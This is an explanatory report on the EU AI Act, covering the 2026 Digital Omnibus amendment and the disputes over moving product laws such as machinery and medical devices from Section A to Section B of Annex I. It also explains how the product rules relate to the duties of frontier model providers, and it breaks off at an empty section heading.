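# The EU AI Act: the Annex I disputes and the problem of updating the law for frontier models

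## What does the AI Act regulate, and where do Annex I and frontier models fit?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. It applies to companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters, and to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use what their systems produce. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time, through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

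Most of the Act is about AI systems, and one chapter is about AI models. A system is what somebody uses, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A model is the trained component inside it. The amended text, set out in full in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different systems. People call the most capable of these models at any given time frontier models, though the Act doesn't use that term. The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or model and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses a system in the course of its work.

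### The main groups of rules

The Act's strictest rules are outright bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and reading the emotions of employees or pupils. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, added by the 2026 amendment, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026.

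High-risk systems come next and take up most of the Act. Companies may sell them only after meeting a long list of requirements. Chapter IV sets much lighter duties on transparency. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video as artificial. Makers of systems that fall into none of these groups, such as spam filters, have almost no duties under the Act.

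The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from this ranking of systems by risk. Chapter V places duties on the company that makes the model, whatever others later do with it. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, have extra duties. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities for that class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

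The maximum fines also differ. According to the legal reference site Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, they are €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The lower maximum also applies to providers of general-purpose models.

### Two ways of being high-risk

The first way, in Article 6(1), runs through Annex I, a list of twenty EU product-safety laws. As European Commission's *Article 6* sets them out, two conditions must both hold:

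- The AI system is a safety component of a product that one of those laws covers, or is itself such a product.
- The law in question requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product, which means a check by an outside body before sale.

A component meets the first condition if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. In a lift, an AI system that stops the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component. The Act excludes functions that serve only performance or convenience, such as shortening waiting times, unless a malfunction could hurt somebody. Software that reads medical scans can also meet the condition by being a medical device itself.

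Annex I currently has two sections, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* page. Section A contains eleven laws, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) describe them as laws based on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product rules. Section B contains nine, including those on cars, tractors, trains, marine equipment, drones and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to Section A products but are supposed to reach Section B products later, through each sector's own rules.

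The second way a system can count as high-risk is under Article 6(2), which covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. What matters is the system's purpose, and it need not be part of a product. The list includes scoring exams, sorting CVs, deciding who gets a loan and identifying people at a distance by their faces. Most of these systems help decide what happens to a person, whereas Annex I concerns products that could injure someone, though Annex III also includes safety components of critical infrastructure.

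Annex III has an exception that Annex I lacks. A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a human has already finished. The provider makes that judgement itself, but must document it and register the system. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Many cases are borderline, and the Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with worked examples. The Commission released drafts of its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May and consulted on them until 23 July.

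### What the high-risk rules require

Articles 8 to 15 contain the main requirements. Suppose a company makes software that looks for tumours on scans. Under Article 9, it must run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. It must identify foreseeable dangers, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them through design, and test the result before sale. Article 10 requires the scans used for training and testing to be relevant, representative of the patients the software will be used on and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company must also look for biases in the scans that could harm some groups of patients.

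Article 11 also requires technical documentation that an authority can use to judge whether the system complies. The software must automatically log its operation (Article 12) and come with instructions for the hospital that describe the software's accuracy and where it is likely to fail (Article 13).

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The radiologist must be able to understand the software's limits, override its output and stop it. She should also stay alert to what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including defences against attacks specific to AI, such as the deliberate corruption of training data.

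Article 8 ties these duties to the state of the art and allows the maker of a Section A product to include the AI documentation in the files that its sector's law already requires. Separate obligations, from Article 16 onwards, include having a quality management system and keeping the documentation for ten years.

Few of these requirements are numerical. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and no article sets a limit on how many tumours a system may miss.

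### How a company shows that it complies

Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request, are meant to fill in the detail. Once the EU has published the reference to a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow the standard get a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may comply by other means, but then they have to show that they meet the requirements.

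Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements before it goes on sale. In its simplest form, internal control, the provider checks its own work. The Act's text, as published on the legal site Springlex, prescribes internal control for points 2 to 8 of Annex III. Only point 1, biometrics, may require the involvement of a notified body. This is an independent organisation, often a testing or certification company, that a member state has designated for the task.

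Products in Section A follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law, and the assessor also examines whether they meet the AI requirements. A notified body does not always have to be involved, although the wording of Article 6(1) suggests that it does. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has fully applied harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026 that adding high-risk AI to a product does not remove this option. But the manufacturer must also have applied standards covering all the AI requirements, or common specifications, which the Commission provides where standards are missing.

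The standards are late, and without them or common specifications, a manufacturer cannot use the self-assessment option and has to go to a notified body. Member states were also late in setting up the system for designating those bodies under the AI Act. Parliament and Council gave both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. As a stopgap, they let bodies already designated under a Section A law assess AI systems as well, on certain conditions, and gave them until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

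### Who does what

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes changes to the Act, writes guidelines and adopts the detailed measures that the Act leaves to it. It alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office, which does this work, is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and in law every mention of the AI Office means the Commission.

The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, pass and amend the Act together. The Commission can change or supplement non-essential parts of it through delegated acts, but the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or within six if either asks for an extension.

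Most day-to-day enforcement is national. Each country has a notifying authority, which designates and monitors notified bodies, and market surveillance authorities, which check systems on sale and can order their withdrawal. The 2026 amendment moved part of this work to the AI Office in Brussels, which now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), estimated that the Commission would need 53 full-time posts for its new tasks and could fill 15 of them by moving people internally.

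### When the rules apply

The dates below come from Article 113 of the consolidated Act, as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers; rules on governance and notified bodies |
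| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; enforcement against model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on non-consensual sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material; end of the transition period for marking synthetic content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |

Before the amendment, the last two dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. A company that has put a type of high-risk system on the market by the relevant new date can generally keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

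In December 2026 the Commission can already enforce the rules on frontier models, but the rules for AI in products, which caused most of the trouble in the negotiations, will not apply for another twenty months.

### Why Annex I and frontier models belong to one story

Annex I lists laws about products such as lifts and pacemakers. A large language model is not that kind of product, so Annex I does not govern frontier models. Chapter V applies to them, whether or not anyone builds them into such a product.

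Both sets of rules can still apply to a single device. Suppose a maker of surgical robots builds a general-purpose model into the robot's control software. The software is then likely to be a high-risk system, and the manufacturer has to meet Articles 8 to 15 for it. The model's provider keeps its own duties under Chapter V. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the manufacturer needs, and the provider cannot avoid this by releasing the model under an open-source licence. But the notified body assesses the robot's AI system, while the Commission supervises the model. The AI Office has new powers over systems whose maker also makes the underlying model, but these powers do not cover Annex I products, which national authorities continue to supervise.

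The 2026 amendment connects the two subjects. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 because the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Any postponement had to become law before that date. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations omnibus on AI* (2026) records that Parliament confirmed its negotiating position on 25 March 2026, that the first three-way political meeting with the Council and Commission took place the next day, and that negotiators had settled most of the text by 17 April. The hardest argument was about which product laws should stay in Section A of Annex I. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

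The amendment barely deals with frontier models. Within Chapter V, it changes only one paragraph, Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses the codes of practice that model providers can use to show compliance. Lack of time only partly explains this. None of the nine groups of measures listed in the memorandum to the European Commission's proposal concerned the duties of model providers, so a longer negotiation might also have left Chapter V largely unchanged. But there was little reason to add the chapter at that point. It had applied for less than a year, and reopening it in the spring of 2026 would probably have put the postponement at risk.

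## What changes when a product law moves from Section A to Section B of Annex I?

Moving a product law from Section A to Section B changes who has to act on the AI Act's requirements. In Section A this is the product's maker, while in Section B it is the European Commission, which has to consider the requirements when it next writes the sector's rules. The move does not change which AI systems count as high-risk. Article 6(1) sets the same test for both sections, and the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use a single definition of "safety component" for every sector in Annex I, even where a sector's own law defines the term differently.

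### The two lists as enacted in 2024

The Act as adopted (Council of the European Union, 2024) listed twelve laws in Section A, covering machinery, toys, recreational boats, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). Radio equipment includes phones, smartwatches and most other things that connect wirelessly. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B.

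Section B had eight laws, and the Act inserted a clause into each one that obliges the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account.

| Section B law in 2024 | AI Act article | Commission measures that the clause covers |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation security | 102 | Specifications and procedures for approving and using security equipment |
| Farm and forestry vehicles | 103 | Delegated acts |
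| Motorcycles, three-wheelers and quadricycles | 104 | Delegated acts |
| Marine equipment | 105 | Technical specifications and testing standards |
| Rail interoperability | 106 | Delegated and implementing acts |
| Approval of motor vehicles | 107 | Delegated acts |
| Civil aviation (drones only) | 108 | Delegated and implementing acts under six articles |
| General safety of motor vehicles | 109 | Implementing acts on automated vehicles |

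Article 110, which people often cite with these provisions, lets consumer organisations bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act and has nothing to do with products.

Annex I lists the civil aviation regulation only where it concerns drones and their equipment, so an airliner is not an Annex I product. But the clauses that Article 108 inserts into that regulation refer to AI safety components without mentioning drones. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council added clauses to seven more articles of the regulation, calling this a technical correction.

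### Why there are two lists

The split between Sections A and B follows two traditions of product law. Under the "new approach", which the EU adopted in 1985 and later developed into the New Legislative Framework, a law sets the essential safety requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. Manufacturers choose from a set of assessment procedures. The European Commission describes eight main ones, labelled A to H, ranging from a check by the manufacturer alone to a notified body's involvement in both design and production. The AI Act follows the same framework (confirmed in a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), so it was fairly easy to attach to laws of this kind.

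Cars are regulated under an older system called type-approval, which the EU has used since 1970. A public authority approves a type of vehicle after tests against detailed technical specifications, and the company may then sell vehicles that match the approved type. Many of the specifications come from United Nations agreements that countries outside the EU also use. It is not obvious how a general requirement for "appropriate" accuracy, with the details left to European standards, would fit into this system.

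Recital 49 of the AI Act gives the official reason for treating these sectors separately. The Commission is to respect the "technical and regulatory specificities of each sector" and not interfere with that sector's existing authorities, assessment procedures and enforcement. Article 112(12) applies the same principle to future amendments of the Act that concern Section B laws.

The division between the two sections isn't perfectly clean. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), a paper by a trade association that wanted to move all of Section A into Section B, points out that the marine equipment directive belongs to the New Legislative Framework and was in Section B from the start, but then counts marine equipment among the regimes outside that framework. The directive is a hybrid that uses notified bodies but takes much of its technical content from international maritime conventions. It is a reasonable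 but small precedent for putting a law of the newer kind in Section B.

### How Section A works

The maker first establishes that the AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1). The product law and Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act then apply together. The product law covers the dangers of the product as a whole, while the articles cover problems specific to AI, which the European Parliament and Council say include bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. The maker also takes on the provider's duties from Article 16 onwards.

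Under Article 43(3), a single assessment covers both sets of requirements and the company's quality management system. If a notified body is involved, it can ask for the training and test data, and for access to the trained model if it still can't reach a conclusion. If the training data are the problem, the maker has to retrain the system before applying again.

Article 8(2) lets manufacturers merge the AI documentation into their existing files. Article 9(10) allows a similar merger for risk management, so a device maker can keep one risk file with a part on AI, and Article 17(3) does so for quality management. By 1 August 2027, the Commission has to publish guidelines on using all three provisions.

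DIGITALEUROPE complains that makers must run two legally distinct assessments that they cannot merge. That seems to conflict with Article 43(3), and the same paper later describes the procedure as integrated. Its better point is that merging the files doesn't remove overlapping requirements or make mismatched definitions agree. For example, "risk" does not mean quite the same thing in medical-device law as in the AI Act. A company may therefore have to answer similar questions twice, even with one assessment and one set of files.

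### How Section B works

An AI system in a Section B product is still classified first, but if it is high-risk, Article 2(2) then excludes it from most of the Act. In the 2024 version, only Article 6(1), the inserted clauses and the review provisions in Article 112 applied to such a system. The amended version lists Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 112 and the new Article 60a, which lets member states permit trials of these systems in real-world conditions, for instance on public roads. The rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test programmes, apply only once the sector's law has incorporated the AI requirements.

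That list doesn't include Articles 8 to 15, the duties of providers and deployers, or the AI Act's fines. A carmaker that trains an emergency brake on poor data therefore can't be in breach of Article 10, only of a vehicle rule on the subject, if the Commission has written one.

Article 2(2) restricts the Act only for high-risk systems. A voice assistant in the same car, which endangers nobody if it fails, isn't high-risk, so the Act's ordinary transparency rules still apply to it. On a literal reading, the strange result is that more of the Act applies directly to the maker of the voice assistant than to the maker of the brake.

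### How strong is a duty to "take into account"?

The inserted clauses bind the Commission only loosely. Most begin with "when adopting", so they apply only if the Commission decides to adopt a measure. They cover only Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15). They set no deadline and don't require any particular level of protection in the resulting measures.

The duty still has some legal force, because the EU courts could probably annul a measure if the Commission had ignored the AI requirements altogether. It would be much harder to challenge a measure if the Commission had considered them and concluded that most did not suit the sector, because recital 49 provides for that kind of judgement. The machinery clause imposes a stronger duty, requiring the Commission to adopt rules that reflect the AI requirements and that apply by 2 August 2028.

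The clauses for the original Section B laws have applied only since 27 July 2026. In the amendment of that month, the European Parliament and Council wrote that the sectoral laws "will, in due course, incorporate" requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, so this work was still to be done two years after the AI Act entered into force.

For cars, the EU's main rules on approving fully automated driving systems date from 2022. They require makers to have a safety management system and to report on how the vehicles perform in service, but the Commission wrote them before the AI Act existed, so they are not evidence that the new duty works. In aviation, the EU's Aviation Safety Agency, which prepares technical rules for the Commission, opened a consultation in November 2025 on draft specifications for trustworthy AI, which draw on the AI Act's high-risk requirements. These respond more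 directly to the Act, but a draft specification does not bind aircraft makers.

### Two products, two routes

The software that looks for tumours on medical scans and an AI system that brakes a car when somebody steps into the road are both high-risk. The scan software is a medical device and normally needs a notified body's approval. The braking system is a safety component because of its purpose. According to the European Commission, even lane assistance sold as a convenience can qualify as a safety component, because a car that steers unexpectedly can cause a collision.

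A notified body checks the scan software against the Medical Devices Regulation today. From 2 August 2028, it will also check new types of software against Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Finding a notified body to do this may be difficult. DIGITALEUROPE cites an estimate from Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, that only about 20 of the 44 bodies plan to seek designation under the Act.

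The hospital has its own duties as a deployer. Under Article 26 it must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, watch for problems and generally keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Suppose the software misses a tumour and the patient dies. The maker has to report the death under the Medical Devices Regulation within ten days at most. Article 73 of the AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, but it makes an exception for medical devices. Their makers report under the AI Act only when the incident involves a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, which might be the case if the software systematically missed tumours in patients of one ethnic group. The AI Act therefore adds less to accident reporting here than it does for a lift, where Article 73 applies in full. It adds more to the investigation, because the authorities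 can use the logs and the documentation about the training data.

To get an emergency brake approved, the carmaker applies to a national approval authority, such as Germany's Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, and a designated technical service runs the tests. The main technical rules are in UN Regulation No 152, which requires the car to react to a stationary car, a slower car and a crossing pedestrian at specified speeds. These tests are demanding, and they cover what the brake does more precisely than anything in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. But they have no equivalent of Article 10's requirements on training data.

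The EU has required emergency brakes in all new cars since July 2024, and their approval doesn't depend on the AI Act's timetable. On 2 August 2028 the brakes will formally become high-risk AI systems, but nothing will change for carmakers that day unless the Commission has already added AI requirements to the vehicle rules.

It isn't obvious how the Commission would do so. The clause in Article 109 concerns the part of the general safety regulation on automated vehicles, and the requirement to fit emergency brakes is in a different part. That leaves Article 107, which covers delegated acts updating the list of technical rules a vehicle must meet to be approved. If the rule on that list is a UN regulation, the Commission can't rewrite it alone, because the EU has to negotiate changes with the other countries that use it.

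Suppose the brake fails to react and the car kills a pedestrian. The police investigate as they would any fatal crash, and can use the event data recorder, which stores information from the seconds around a collision. If the carmaker finds the vehicle type poses a serious risk, it must immediately inform the authorities, who can order a recall. The Commission can also impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle. For a defect in a popular model, the total could exceed the AI Act's maximum fine for most breaches.

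The victim's family has the same claim to compensation whichever section the product is in. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

### What Section B may leave out

Some of the losses would remain even if the Commission copied every requirement it has to consider. Those requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, cover the design of a system. The older Section B clauses do not mention Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, which cover quality management systems, log keeping, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. But Parliament and Council included those four articles in the clause for machinery.

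The Commission has to consider Article 12, on automatic logging, for cars and trains, but the clause that requires this doesn't cover Article 19, on how long the provider keeps the logs. A crash recorder is only a partial substitute, because a few seconds of data from one collision won't show that an automatic braking system has been misreading a certain kind of junction for months.

Neither the older clauses nor the one for machinery covers the deployer's duties in Article 26. This makes no difference to private drivers, whom the Act doesn't count as deployers, but it can matter at work. Article 26 requires an employer to tell its workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary training. A rail company using AI to monitor train speeds has neither duty under the AI Act, though labour law or rail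 safety law may impose similar ones.

Moving a product law to Section B weakens the protection of fundamental rights, but less than it first appears. The duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before use, and a person's right to an explanation of a decision, apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III. They don't apply to a lift or a medical device in Section A unless it also has one of those uses. Makers of Section A products must, however, look for bias in their data and manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to safety. Authorities that protect those rights can also obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority. A vehicle test with standard dummies may not reveal that a braking system recognises wheelchair users less reliably than other pedestrians, whereas a maker subject to Article 10 would have to examine its data for such gaps.

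Moving a law to Section B can also leave a gap before the Commission acts. DIGITALEUROPE reports a finding by TÜV AI.Lab, a company set up by German testing and certification firms, that eleven of the twelve laws originally in Section A contained no requirements specific to AI. The association replies that this describes the laws before the Commission has added anything to them. That is true, but it also describes a law when it first moves to Section B. If the AI Act's requirements start to apply before the Commission has written equivalents for that sector, the product's maker has to meet only its general safety rules.

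## Which product sectors wanted to leave Section A, and who objected?

Makers of machinery, medical devices and electronics campaigned to leave Section A. In March 2026 the European Parliament went further and proposed deleting the section, which would have moved all twelve of its laws to Section B, including those on toys, lifts and gas appliances.

The proposal came from a joint report by Parliament's committees on the internal market and civil liberties. The members (MEPs) responsible for it were Arba Kokalari, a Swede from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. Under the proposal, the Commission would add AI requirements to each sector's rules through secondary legislation. DIGITALEUROPE, which campaigned for the change, quotes a clause saying that these requirements "shall not go beyond" those in the AI Act. Such a clause protects companies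 from stricter requirements, but it doesn't guarantee that the sector requirements would be as strict as the Act's.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position in late March by 569 votes to 45 (Conventus Law, 2026). The position included the Annex I change, the postponement of the high-risk rules and the ban on sexual deepfakes, so the margin is weak evidence of what MEPs thought about Annex I, although DIGITALEUROPE called support for that change "strong and cross-party".

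Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating presidency, responded in a note of 17 April, *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (Council of the EU, 2026). It reported "no support in the Council" for such a radical change. It argued that the change would leave products such as medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery "largely exempted from the high-risk rules" for the foreseeable future, and that supervision would differ between sectors.

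Governments were less united about moving some sectors than about moving all of them. A week earlier, DIGITALEUROPE had claimed that economy ministries in France, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Finland and Poland were open to the idea or something like it. Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament* (2026), a news report from early May, lists Spain among the countries opposed, along with Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary. Both accounts of Spain may be right, since an economy ministry doesn't settle a government's position alone. Germany instead wanted sector rules to take precedence wherever they overlapped with the AI Act.

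### Machinery

Machinery makers had a better case than most, because the EU's machinery law already deals with AI. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A machine with such behaviour must stay within its defined task and space. It must record data about its safety decisions, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The regulation is probably the one Section A law in which TÜV AI.Lab found requirements specific to AI.

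A robot arm might use a camera and a neural network to stop when a worker comes too close. Both laws require its maker to assess the risks, show that the system is reliable, provide for logging and let people intervene. DIGITALEUROPE adds that the two laws define "safety component" slightly differently and also differ on "substantial modification", a change that requires a new assessment of the product. A software update could therefore trigger a new assessment under one law but not the other.

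The association also objects that makers can no longer assess their own products when AI standards are missing. The Machinery Regulation already requires an outside assessment for self-evolving safety components, so nothing changes for them. The objection is stronger for software that its maker trains once and then freezes, which is less clearly "self-evolving".

The main thing the Machinery Regulation lacks is a counterpart to Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers training data. If the arm's developers trained it mostly on pictures of people standing up, it might not recognise somebody kneeling to pick up a tool. The Machinery Regulation requires the machine to be safe, so an assessor could still catch the fault in testing, but it doesn't require the maker to check whether the training pictures represent the people on a factory floor.

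According to DIGITALEUROPE, the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) wrote to Germany's labour minister on 23 March that the move would take protection away from people who work alongside machines. DIGITALEUROPE replied that the product laws exist to protect users and workers. That is a fair answer on physical injury, but it doesn't cover the employer's duties under the AI Act to inform staff and train whoever oversees the system.

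### Medical devices and diagnostics

Medical device law contains little about AI, but it requires clinical evidence, risk and quality management, monitoring after sale and, for most AI software, a notified body's approval. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, a paper by the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The maker already has to demonstrate clinical validity and manage safety throughout the product's life, and the association argues that a separate AI assessment would only duplicate this.

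The example assumes a separate assessment, but the AI Act provides for a combined one. It also omits a gap in the device laws, which "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems", according to official guidance on how the laws fit together from the group of national device authorities (MDCG, 2025). A clinical study can show good accuracy on average, but Article 10 requires the company to check whether groups of patients are missing from its data.

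One of DIGITALEUROPE's two more specific complaints is that the AI Act's test is "substantial modification" while device law's is "significant change", so a software update may count under one law but not the other. This is a practical problem, especially for companies that retrain their software often.

The other concerns the meaning of risk. The AI Act requires risks to be reduced "as far as technically ...", while device law accepts a risk that the clinical benefit justifies. DIGITALEUROPE concludes that no manufacturer can do both, but the two laws don't contradict each other. Article 9 of the AI Act also allows for residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable", and the Medical Devices Regulation also requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible without harming the balance of benefit and risk. The wording still differs, and a cautious lawyer would want guidance on it.

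The industry's fear of another layer of rules comes from its experience when the EU replaced its old device directives with the current regulations. According to DIGITALEUROPE, certification times rose from 9–12 months to 12–24 months, and costs rose by 260%. But the EU was replacing an entire body of law, so these figures are a poor guide to the cost of adding AI requirements to an existing assessment.

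Health groups opposed moving medical devices out of Section A. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned MEPs before the vote that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" without any "meaningful high-risk obligations". It argued that Parliament's plan to "mirror" the AI Act's requirements in device law would not close this gap. DIGITALEUROPE reports that associations of European doctors (CPME) and hospitals (HOPE) also wanted devices to stay in Section A, because the AI Act gave manufacturers and healthcare providers clarity and consistency. DIGITALEUROPE replies to such critics that "No product is excluded" and that only the procedure changes. The classification does stay the same on paper, but the critics are concerned with what manufacturers have to do before the Commission has written the new rules.

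The European Commission had weakened its own case for keeping other products in Section A. Its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 left both medical device laws there, but on 16 December it proposed moving them to Section B in a separate reform of those laws. In February, DIGITALEUROPE's position paper *AI omnibus* (2026) called this "a critical turning point" and asked for the same treatment for machinery, radio equipment and the other Annex I products. According to Casovan's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (2026), the Commission did not support Parliament's general transfer. The Commission could consistently want to move the two device laws and leave the other ten where they were, but it was in the awkward position of defending Section A for lifts while proposing to take pacemakers out of it.

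The device reform is still going through the legislature. In June 2026, the Council of the EU's progress report *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* recorded that several governments supported a single framework for AI-enabled devices, while some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector. Parliament was then aiming to vote in early 2027. Its health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report by the regulatory professionals' society RAPS. The member states adopted their joint position on 8 December 2026. The same day, *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by the German testing companies' association TÜV-Verband, warned of weaker AI safety requirements.

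Medical devices remain in Section A for now. But the high-risk rules for products don't start until 2 August 2028. If the device reform takes effect before then and still moves medical devices out of Section A, the AI Act's requirements may never apply directly to them. In September, TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) had already described this move as a "Sektor-Exit" (sector exit) alongside the device reform.

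Some people outside the industry also support moving the AI rules into device law. Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation in Dresden, told Medical Device Network after Parliament's vote that he welcomed the change. His one "major caveat" was that nobody knew when or whether it would happen.

### Radio equipment

Electronics companies complained less about doing the same work twice than about which of their products would be high-risk. The Radio Equipment Directive protects people's health and safety, but also protects the radio spectrum and limits electromagnetic interference. If an AI program that tunes a phone's antenna fails, the phone may break the directive's rules on interference without putting anyone in danger. Makers wanted an assurance that such a program would not count as a safety component. The Council of the EU drafted text that would have excluded interests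 "such as risks related to the use of radio spectrum" from the test for safety components.

The directive has no requirements written for AI. Since August 2025 it has required many internet-connected devices to protect networks, personal data and users' money, which overlaps with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It has no close equivalent to the AI Act's other high-risk requirements. For example, a smartwatch might call for help when its wearer falls but not be sold as a medical device. If it qualifies as high-risk, the AI Act, unlike the directive, obliges its maker to check that the fall-detection data include, say, frail people who slide slowly to the floor.

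The case for a full transfer was therefore fairly weak. The companies' best complaint was about the scope of "safety component", and Parliament and the Council could fix that by changing the definition, without moving the directive.

### Toys, lifts and the rest

There is little evidence of a campaign for the remaining laws. DIGITALEUROPE says the 48 associations behind a March 2026 industry letter came from the automotive, agriculture, medical-device, machinery and electronics sectors "and beyond". Cars and tractors were already in Section B. Toys, lifts, boats, cableways, gas appliances and protective equipment seem to have been included because Parliament chose to abolish Section A.

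Makers of products such as lifts had less to gain from leaving Section A than machinery makers did. A lift has to be safe whether or not AI controls its doors, and its manufacturer already assesses risks and keeps technical files, so there is some overlap with the AI Act. But if lift law has no requirements on training data or automatic logs, the AI Act's requirements on them duplicate nothing, and removing lifts from Section A could leave a larger gap than removing machinery would.

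Toys caused the most public concern. The EU's new toy regulation, adopted in 2025, requires makers to consider children's mental health as well as their physical safety, but it applies only from 2030. According to DIGITALEUROPE, BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, warned that taking toys and smartwatches out of the AI Act would put consumers at greater risk. DIGITALEUROPE gave the same answer to this as it gave the doctors.

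### How long would the replacement rules take?

DIGITALEUROPE reports that the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, expected a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years. Thirty-two civil society organisations, including BEUC and the digital-rights network EDRi, warned in a 7 April letter of a "structural gap" in protection.

DIGITALEUROPE replied that the critics were assuming twelve new laws, each passed by Parliament and the Council, when the Commission could use delegated acts. It said the postponement to August 2028 would give the Commission time, and any further delay would be "negligible". Delegated acts are usually quicker than new laws, but the claim of a negligible delay is much harder to believe. By the association's own account, the Commission would first adopt the acts and then ask the standards bodies for sector standards, which technical committees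 would have to write. The committee working on the general AI standards started much earlier and is still behind schedule, and the sectors originally in Section B were still waiting for their AI requirements in July 2026. The five-to-ten-year forecast is a guess by an interested party, but a gap of some years was likelier than a negligible one.

Both sides used the state of the standards to support their case. DIGITALEUROPE expected the general AI standards to cover only part of the law and to suit some sectors badly, and it wanted specialists in each sector to adapt them. Casovan reports that Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European standards work on AI, hoped for no structural changes because they would "invalidate some of the foundations" of several years' work. Sector committees would probably write more usable standards for a surgical robot than a general committee could, but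 they would start later.

The Italian MEP Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the original AI Act, warned of fragmentation into "twelve separate compliance logics" (Bracy, 2026, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*). DIGITALEUROPE answered that many national authorities already share enforcement, and that nobody says the AI Act has broken down because cars are in Section B. But having different authorities apply one text is a smaller problem than having different texts, and the car example proves little while the vehicle rules still lack the requirements in question.

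Each side also accused the other of self-interest. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the DGB called the campaign a pretext for weakening safety obligations. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that testing companies earn money from compulsory third-party assessments, but its own members would save money without them. McNamara, whose name was on Parliament's report, had no such stake, and his criticism was more telling. He accepted the case for reducing overlap but warned that applying AI rules through sector laws could prove "deregulatory rather than simplifying".

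### Where the €600,000 comes from

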